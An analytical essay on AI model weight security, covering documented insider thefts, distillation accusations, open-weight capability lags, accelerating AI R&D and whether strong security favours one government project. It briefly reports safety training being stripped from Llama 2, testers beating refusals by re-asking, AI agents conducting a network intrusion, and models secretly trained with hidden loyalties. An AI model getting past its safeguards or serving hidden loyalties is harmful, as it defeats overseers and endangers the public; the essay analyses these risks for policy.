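His case has become stronger on one point. In 2024 the dangerous models didn't exist yet, but a thief who took the weights of OpenAI's Astra would have a dangerous model immediately.

Ladish gives another reason to expect thieves to handle a model less safely than its developer would. A developer that doesn't fully trust its model may plan to monitor it closely and limit what it may do. An organisation desperate enough to steal the model is probably under pressure to catch up and unlikely to follow that plan. The model's own refusals wouldn't stop the thieves for long either. Ladish's group, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

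A stolen copy would also make an agreement to slow AI development harder to enforce. Inspectors could look for the huge data centres and months of heavy electricity use that training a frontier model requires. A thief skips the training, so inspectors would have to find the much smaller number of chips needed to run the finished model.

These are good reasons to fear theft, but they don't show that a developer's monopoly is harmless, and Aschenbrenner wasn't really trying to show that. He was comparing an American lead with a Chinese one, and he assumed that a democracy's lead would serve its people. Critics of weight security doubt that assumption. They could accept everything he wrote about Chinese spies and still worry about the power held by the chief executive of an American AI company.

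### The thefts that have reached court

The best-documented cases involve employees, and as far as the public record shows, none of them took model weights.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was founding a company in China and telling investors that it could copy Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

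Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that he had meant to help China's government or had known that the theft would. His theft convictions stand. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison and that the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling. The United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the start-up programme that had given it seed money, and three related firms. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

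A more recent case is closer to conventional spying, although the evidence has not yet been tested at trial. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days after the discovery. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

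Prosecutors have since also alleged that the engineer had Saudi backing (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026). They also allege that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). The engineer is contesting the case and was released on bond in November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

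Two cases are a small sample, and they probably overrepresent clumsy thieves, because skilled ones are less likely to be caught. The judge in Ding's case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding went on copying for about a year, which is evidence that taking valuable secrets from a leading AI company doesn't require a great power. Documents are much easier to remove than weights, though, because two thousand pages fit in a few emails, while a trillion-weight model takes weeks to copy out over a deliberately slow connection.

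The cases do fit the claim about who benefits, since neither beneficiary would have given the public any say over AI. Ding hoped to build a private company, and if American prosecutors are right about the engineer at OpenAI, the other beneficiary would have been a monarchy.

### A state, a gang and a leaker

The thief's identity matters as much as the theft.

| Thief | Chance of taking well-protected weights | Ability to use them | Likely effect on everyone else |
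|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Reasonable, if it makes the theft a top priority | Thousands of copies in its own data centres | A second powerful holder, probably in secret |
| Criminal group | Poor, unless an insider helps or security is below SL3 | A few copies on rented or stolen chips | More fraud and extortion, and perhaps resale to other groups |
| Leaking employee | Depends on access and on limits on copying | Needs no hardware if the aim is to publish | Anyone with suitable chips can run the model |

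A state would gain the most from stolen weights. It could use them to look for flaws in foreign networks, speed up its own AI research or watch its own population. It would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, because a developer that learned of it would fix the security flaw that allowed it and might change the systems the state hoped to attack.

A criminal group would want to make money from stolen weights, not change the balance of power between governments, and its victims would be ordinary people and businesses. The greater danger is resale. If the group sold copies to ten buyers, each could sell to ten more, and the model might soon reach someone who wanted to build a weapon.

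Gangs may not stay so far behind states at stealing weights. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes an intrusion in which AI agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. This suggests that a lack of skilled labour may become less of an obstacle for thieves.

A public leak by an employee is the hard case for defenders of weight security, because it would spread access to the model. Universities, hospitals, smaller companies, and journalists with enough money to rent the chips could run it. Auditors could examine it for hidden loyalties without the developer's permission. But the leak would also give the weights to every state and gang that had failed to steal them, and nobody could recall the copies.

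An employee who believes that executives are misusing a model could publish evidence of the misuse instead of leaking the weights. This would tell the public what it most needs to know without also giving people the means to build weapons. Outsiders wouldn't be able to test the model themselves, but in most cases publishing only the evidence seems far better.

### Would a second holder restrain the first?

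Rivals with equally good AI can make a takeover harder, so perhaps a theft would do some good even if only a foreign state gained power. Foreign analysts with a copy of the weights might, for example, discover that the developer's leaders had secretly trained the model to serve them.

How much this would help depends on how the two holders compare. Let *a* be the chance that the developer seriously abuses sole control of the model. Suppose that a second holder would prevent a fraction *r* of those abuses, and has a chance *b* of committing an equally serious abuse of its own. The expected number of serious abuses then changes from *a* to *a*(1 − *r*) + *b*. The theft makes things better only if

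*b* < *ra*

If the developer has a 10% chance of abusing its position and a second holder would prevent a quarter of those abuses, theft reduces the overall risk of abuse only if the second holder's own chance of abuse is below 2.5%, a quarter of the developer's. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out any extra risk of war between the two. But unless the second holder restrains the developer very effectively, it must be much less likely to abuse its position than the developer is, which is a demanding condition for a thief to meet.

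*r* would probably be low for a foreign spy agency, because it would have to reveal its theft to warn anyone. If it discovered a secret loyalty in the developer's model, it might prefer to exploit it or to blackmail the person the model served. It might even welcome a coup in a rival country if it expected the new rulers to be weaker or easier to deal with.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that two rivals may restrain each other abroad without limiting what either does at home. Soviet spies helped their country end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1949, and fear of retaliation probably helped keep the two countries from fighting each other directly. That fear did nothing to protect people from the government they lived under. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the risk of a wider war gave other powers one reason to stay out.

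AI models may also deter less well than bombs. A bomb in a silo remains a threat for decades, while a stolen model falls behind as its developer builds better ones. A government can usually tell who has launched a missile at it, but it may not notice that someone is using AI to manipulate its officials, and then it can't retaliate.

A second developer in the same country would probably be a better check on the first than a thief would. It can complain to a court, publish what it finds and hire the first company's unhappy employees without having to admit to a crime. The value of having rivals is therefore a reason to keep several lawful developers near the frontier, but it gives little support for making weights easier to steal.

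### If the developer's own government is the danger

Many people who worry about concentrated power fear a head of state more than a CEO. This may seem to strengthen the case for weaker security, since a company that secures its weights could be guarding them for an abusive government.

The risk that an American president would misuse AI mostly strengthens the case for good security, because American intelligence agencies are among the most capable attackers in the world. If an American company's defences can't stop a top state agency, a president willing to break the law could have the weights copied in secret. If the weights were secure, the president would have to demand them openly, through a contract, a statute or an emergency order. Employees could then refuse, judges could intervene, and newspapers could report the demand.

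Protection against a developer's own government is weakest at SL5, because the agencies that helped design the defences would know a great deal about how to get round them. The developer might still be safe from every other government.

A secret copy in a foreign data centre would do little to help citizens facing an abusive government at home, and the theft might even help the president justify secrecy and emergency powers. In the Justice Department's announcement of the arrest at OpenAI, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as a reason to value the president's new AI task force. Any government might respond to spying that way, but a real theft would be very useful to one that wanted fewer limits on its power.

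A copy held by a friendly democracy might do more good. An ally could study the model for hidden loyalties and would have less reason to keep quiet about any it found. But allies can usually get access on agreed terms by asking, and a developer with weak security can't choose which governments break in.

### Is concentrated power the price of stopping mass-casualty weapons?

Some people argue that AI power needs to be somewhat concentrated. They expect advanced AI to make it cheap to design and build weapons that could kill millions of people. If so, the world can't let everyone have an unrestricted copy of the strongest models, and somebody must have enough power to enforce that limit.

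The argument depends on the alternatives failing. Better defences would have to stop every new weapon, since an attacker would need only one to get through. Threats of retaliation may deter a few governments with something to lose, but not thousands of small groups, some of which want to die. Governments can control the materials for a nuclear bomb because enriching uranium takes large, expensive plants, but an engineered microbe might need only a hidden laboratory and ordinary supplies.

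Even if good defences are possible, developing vaccines and installing air filters will take years, and nobody can recall a model after its release. Someone who is optimistic about defence may therefore still want to restrict the strongest models for a while.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness. The chance that at least one of them does so is 2% a year with two holders, almost 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Going from one holder to three adds little to this danger and may provide a real check on abuse, but going from three to a hundred adds a great deal of danger.

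This supports keeping the number of holders small, but not necessarily limiting it to one. It also shows why theft is a poor way to get from one holder to three, since a twentieth holder may be able to steal the weights through the same security flaw as the second.

Weight security can't fully achieve this aim, though, because it stops people from copying existing models but not from training their own. To prevent that, the authorities would have to find and shut down unapproved training runs, and they would need to watch more and more people and buildings as training became cheaper. Supporters of the argument accept this, and are asking for an authority with the best AI, wide powers of surveillance and the strength to overrule anyone who objects.

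An authority with a monopoly on advanced AI could abuse its powers, and nobody would be left to stop it. The argument for monopoly treats the monopolist as a guard against dangerous weapons, but the monopolist would have the models that can design them. It could also call any political opponent's computer a proliferation risk. If the monopolist has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a weapon and a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny, counting only the first danger makes monopoly look far safer than it is.

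Some supporters reply that people could at least survive a tyranny. They think AI would make goods so cheap that even a fairly selfish ruler could give everyone a comfortable life at almost no cost. This is possible, but rulers have starved people they could easily have fed, usually to gain obedience or revenge. A ruler with AI might also never face the things that have ended other tyrannies, such as revolts, palace coups and the aging of trusted lieutenants.

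A better reply is that having only a few models doesn't require having only a few people control them. A country could allow only a few unrestricted models and still have a legislature decide what they may do, with courts and inspectors able to check. That would keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists without giving one person sole command. These safeguards would have to be in place early, because the risk of a coup is probably greatest while a handful of leaders run the first project of this kind, and they would have little reason to hand over control after they had won.

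## How long does a secured lead last before others catch up?

In 2026, open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, were matching the hacking skills of the best closed models about half a year after those models came out. Rivals can catch up without stealing weights by doing the research themselves, reading about someone else's, or training on the answers that the leader's model gives to customers. If these methods stay that quick, good security prolongs a developer's exclusive access by only a few weeks, as in the earlier calculation for a six-month lead. But the half year is counted from a model's release, and the leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released.

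### Catching up without a theft

Securing a model's weights barely slows competitors who develop similar abilities on their own. The big developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and train on much of the same text. Once one company has shown that something works, its competitors know it is worth paying for. In April 2026, for example, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Neither company seems to have had such skills to itself for long.

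Competitors can also catch up through published research, since a paper on a better training method helps every developer that reads it. Security can slow this, because a company that protects its weights will usually protect its unpublished methods too. Distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the leading model's outputs, requires only a customer account.

An open-weight release doesn't help the first competitor catch up, but it gives everyone else that competitor's model. The lag between the leading model and open-weight models therefore measures how long the public waits for similar capabilities. A rival that keeps its weights private may match the leader much sooner.

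### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that performed most like them. The lag is the time between the release of each open-weight model and the release of the closed model it most resembled.

In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The tasks ranged from ones that needed some technical background to ones that needed more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro.

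The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To break in completely, a model had to carry out 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking. Open-weight models therefore look weaker at long attacks than at short exercises. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

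Other estimates are similar. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap in general ability at four to eight months. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, quotes Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, who thought in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
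|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, from outside data | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Strait, June 2026, in Figueiredo | Comparison with leading frontier systems | 5 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because every row comes from the same institute or one of its officials. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag in hacking may be a bit shorter.

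This kind of lag can only be measured after a competitor has caught up, though. GLM-5.2's results show that an open model took four months to match what closed models could do in February. They can't show how long Mythos Preview would go unmatched, and AISI warns against using them to predict that. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, concludes that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. A competitor that was two months behind when this happened would have trailed in ability by much more than two months of normal progress.

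### What distillation can copy

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it objected to outsiders breaking its terms of service and getting around its regional restrictions.

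*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a larger accusation, made in June. In a letter, Anthropic blamed Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic, and said distillation was helping China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview. Alibaba had not commented when the story appeared. Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders have little way to check the accusation.

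If the figures are right, unauthorised distillation is hard to stop. The average account held about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, and a busy programmer might easily send that many. A limit on queries per account would have to be very low to catch this, so the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts belong together. The law doesn't help much either. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that American export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, although Anthropic was asking the government for protection.

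Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but can't make them equal or better. This seems plausible for distillation alone, because a rival can't copy a model until it exists. A company that combines copied answers with good research of its own might do better. Amodei also has a commercial reason to attribute his competitors' progress to copying.

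Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so a would-be monopolist can block this route completely by keeping a model for its own staff, as long as nobody steals the weights. AISI measured its lags while the leading companies were selling access to most of what they made, so competitors might take much longer to catch up with a company that stopped selling.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

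Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights at the end of the month. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model shocked Silicon Valley by nearly matching the performance of the leading American models. TechRadar reports that American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's closed models, and that Moonshot denied it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP". In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

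Reports then spread that some American officials wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature was slightly surprising, because two days before the letter appeared, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) had described the company as opposed to open models.

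The signatories' best argument is about dependence. If hospitals, factories and government agencies all rely on a few closed models, each model is a single point of failure, and it may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. The provider can also raise its prices or withdraw the model, while a customer with its own copy of the weights can keep using it. This matters for power concentration because a company that can switch off everyone else's tools has a lot of influence over them, even if it never plans a coup.

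Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He denied ever asking for a ban and wrote that one would do little for safety, because the people likely to misuse a model are mostly not legitimate American businesses. His best argument against the letter is that nobody can take back a release. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public it can do neither. He doubts that wide access will help defenders as much as attackers, at least in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while vaccinating a population takes years.

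AISI's tests support Amodei's view that safeguards are weak. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The signatories concede that the original developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The signatories and Amodei agree on more than the headlines suggested. Neither side wants a ban, and both favour targeted measures against unlawful copying. But the signatories want restrictions to follow demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release.

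The effect of such a test depends on what counts as a pass. If two models are equally good at designing weapons, the closed one might pass because its developer's filters catch dangerous requests, while the open one would probably fail any realistic test because users can remove its safeguards. A neutral rule would then effectively ban open weights near the frontier, intended or not. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and let other countries take the lead in open models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has raised the related worry that big companies could use safety rules to shut out competitors.

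This means that testing would concentrate power, though that isn't a decisive objection to it, because the difference in risk is real. Amodei's other two proposals, tighter limits on selling chips to China and a crackdown on distillation, would also concentrate power by lengthening the leaders' lead. He wants democracies to hold this lead, and regards an authoritarian government with the strongest AI as the greater danger. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to publishing its best model. Several signatories make their money from chips or cloud computing, and would gain if everybody ran their own models.

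Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $190 an hour, or $1.7 million a year. A large hospital group or university could afford that, but a local newspaper couldn't. Most users would instead pay a hosting company for answers, which costs much less. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

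An opposition party could use an open model to check its own computers for flaws, but it couldn't run as many copies as a frontier developer with several data centres. For some tasks, such as searching a whole country's software for weaknesses, the number of copies may matter as much as how capable the model is.

### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. The companies therefore apparently had little undisclosed lead, but they may have been further ahead of publicly available models, since a company can document a model without releasing it.

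By autumn, Anthropic at least had more advanced AI than it was offering to the public. METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing and model performance. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

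*Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article from 新智元, reports on several unreleased Anthropic models. The newest, which METR calls Model 4, finished training in September or October. It scored 178.6 on an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, which was already public, and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was therefore about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1. Model 4 was at most about two months old at the time, which suggests an internal lead of weeks or a few months.

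The index also shows how fast the lead might grow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

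When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either could explain the drop even if Anthropic is not pulling away from its rivals.

People who follow only public models would have had trouble seeing this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public scores were compatible with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. With the unreleased models included, the scores no longer fit that pattern.

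Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, and Anthropic didn't have to give METR access at all. But it is a problem for outside oversight of a developer with a growing lead, because the facts that outsiders need are often the ones that would help a rival catch up.

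### When a lead of months could be decisive

If a developer's best model helps a lot with building the next one, competitors without that model fall behind faster. Anthropic told investors before its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

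A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger boost to the researchers themselves. In Cotra's account, progress comes from two sources, better algorithms and more training compute. Write *g* for the old growth rate of the first and *c* for that of the second, so that the old total was *g* + *c*. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor *k*, where

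*kg* + *c* = 2(*g* + *c*), and so *k* = 2 + *c*/*g*

The value of *k* is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that progress rises with the square root of each, so with no extra computing power, labour must grow by a factor of *k*², or between four and nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra arrives at a boost of roughly ten times, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. In informal surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated a boost of about twelve times. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement is weak evidence at best.

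Suppose a competitor follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If progress speeds up, the lag stays at six months but the gap in ability grows. At the old pace, the leader is ahead by six months of normal progress. At twice that pace it is ahead by twelve, and at five times by thirty. By METR's main estimate, thirty months of progress at the old pace roughly separates Anthropic's best models of spring 2025 from those of October 2026. A government or company that had to defend its networks with the older models against the newer ones would be in serious trouble, even though it would match the attacker's current ability six months later.

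This example somewhat favours the competitor by assuming it can repeat the leader's path on schedule. It might take longer if the leader stopped selling its best models, which would cut off distillation. On the other hand, progress may never reach five times its old pace, because experiments need chips and good ideas may run out. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's uncertainty range, a six-month lag amounts to less than eight months of progress at the old pace.

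The most likely outcome may be that two or three companies speed up together. They could check one another's power, but all of them would move further ahead of open-weight models and of any legislature or newspaper that relied on those models.

Diffusion is therefore a good answer to the concentration argument as long as developers sell their best models and progress stays near its old pace. It is a much weaker answer if a developer keeps its strongest model inside the company and uses it to build the next one. Stealing that model's weights would then be one of the few ways for a competitor to get both the model and much of the speed-up it provides, assuming the competitor had the chips to use them. Security that would add only weeks to a lead at the old pace could then determine whether a second project is also able to use such a model to build its successor.

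## Does very high security push development into a single government-backed project?

Very high security pushes development towards a single government-backed project, though it doesn't require one. To keep out the best-resourced states, a developer needs some things that only a government can supply. A government that is already vetting staff and guarding data centres may prefer to guard one project rather than five. Power could then become concentrated because rival projects disappear, and not just because one company keeps its best model to itself.

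### How the cost of security favours large firms and the state

Many of the costs of top-level security don't depend on a company's size. A developer must design special hardware and hire people to watch for spies however many customers it has. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $3 billion a year. A company with an annual budget of $30 billion would spend a tenth of it on security, while one with a budget of $6 billion would spend half. If a regulator required this level of security from everyone, smaller developers might have to merge, stop developing frontier models or ask the government for help.

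Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects companies to seek support from their own country's intelligence agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5. That support would give the state leverage, because agencies could decide who works on frontier models by granting or refusing security clearances, and could delay any hardware they supply.

As a customer, the American government already has some leverage over AI developers. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. About two months later, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models. A developer that also relied on the government to protect its weights would find it even harder to refuse the government's requests.

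The need for government help also supports calls to merge projects. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) mentions this need in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* when explaining why the United States might take control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of intellectual work. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

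The government might be able to do this without buying the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A president who used these powers to claim most of the advanced chips would in effect ban large training runs outside the government's project. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this in practice, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

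### Would one project be harder to rob?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the arguments for merging in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that a merger has obvious advantages for security. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have a bigger security budget than any of the companies it replaced, and would probably get the best protection the government had.

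But a single project would also be a more attractive target. A foreign government that saw its rival put everything into one project might attack sooner and with more resources, leaving less time to build defences. The project might also be much larger than the companies it replaced. If three companies with 100 employees each became a government project with 1,000, and every employee had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would rise from 26% to 63%.

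Critics think the comparison should hold total staff and spending constant, in which case one project should be easier to defend because its engineers would have to check one set of software instead of three. Hadshar and Davidson reply that these totals wouldn't stay the same, because a government that centralised development to beat China would probably spend far more on it. This seems likely, though most of the new employees wouldn't need access to the weights.

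A more serious criticism is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If three companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to get into only one. More projects with the same capability may also mean more people who could talk carelessly or turn out to be spies.

Suppose that each of three companies has a 3% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one company loses them is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. If one company is careless and its own risk is 20%, the combined risk rises to 25%, and it can't fall below 20% however well the other two protect themselves. A single project with a 3% risk looks much safer than three companies in either case.

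That comparison assumes that thieves don't respond to the merger. Thieves who would have made one serious attempt on each of the three companies might instead make three on the merged project. With a 3% chance of success each time, the risk is 8.7% again. Merging three well-defended companies then doesn't reduce the risk. If one company is careless, raising it to the standard of the others removes most of the danger without a merger.

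The companies' models may also differ in capability, so someone who steals from the company with the weakest security may get a model a year behind the best one. A merged project could use all three companies' chips to train a stronger model than any of them would have had alone, so a successful theft would do more harm.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They are more confident that merging projects would protect weights from criminals and less capable states than from China, which has great skill and a strong motive.

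One critic objected that harder targets should discourage China too. Hadshar and Davidson agreed, other things being equal, but expected China to be discouraged less than others because it is better at theft. A merger might also convince Chinese leaders that they couldn't reach AGI first without stealing the weights. The same critic doubted that earlier attacks would matter much, because the models would be less dangerous then. Hadshar and Davidson granted this but weren't confident that strong security would be in place by the time the models became dangerous.

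### What disappears with the rivals

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose secret loyalties or other abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, because no competitor could take its customers.

A single project would also be closer to the government, and a president could supervise it more closely than five companies. A president and a company's leaders can restrain each other while they are separate, but a merger could put them on the same side.

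A government could try to preserve some competition inside the monopoly by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. It could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. The authors doubt that such rules would last, because a company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive, while a monopoly does so only as long as somebody makes it. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

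Some critics think Hadshar and Davidson worry too much about access, since capabilities spread anyway and people can wait a few more years for better AI. Hadshar and Davidson reply that their concern is the imbalance of power, not the wait. They think a huge imbalance, even a brief one, makes totalitarian rule more likely. Their reply is strongest if progress is fast, because a few years would then be long enough for the group with the best AI to make itself very hard to remove.

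The authors acknowledge that they aren't security experts, and that they might change their minds if good enough protection turned out to be possible for one project but not for several. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals below 10%. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater, or who expects stolen models to produce weapons that could end civilisation, could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a merger.

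They reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Two projects that each cost *C* and split total revenue *R* equally can both break even if *R* is at least 2*C*. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. A government that wants to be closely involved for security reasons can hire several contractors, as it does for weapons.

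### Securing several developers

The simplest alternative to a merger is for the government to protect all frontier developers. It could warn them about foreign spies, pay for secure hardware and vet their staff. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't do this, and they expect it to want to keep the weights away from China. The government could instead set a high security standard and rely on the large profits at stake to motivate companies to meet it.

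A security standard without funding burdens smaller developers most, so it could cause some of the mergers it was meant to make unnecessary. Subsidised protection keeps more companies in business but makes them depend on the state. Cheaper security technology would help with both problems. For example, if Anthropic's experimental security projects produced something useful and the company shared it, other developers could protect their weights for less.

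Anthropic's policy has a clause on a shared safety regime whose members needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. Such a regime offers another way to keep several developers rather than a single project.

The reasoning is that theft does less harm if the thief must follow the same safety rules as the victim. A developer whose rivals all had to monitor their models and keep them away from terrorists could worry less about one of them stealing its model. Developers would also have less reason to hide security problems from one another, and could share what they knew about attacks.

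A safety agreement among companies would save little on security unless the strongest states also joined. If every American company joined but China didn't, each company would still have to keep out Chinese intelligence, which is far more capable of theft than any American rival, so the standard would stay near the SL4 that Anthropic recommends. If China and the other leading states joined too, and inspectors could catch cheating, the most capable remaining attackers might be criminal gangs and weaker states, and a lower standard might be enough.

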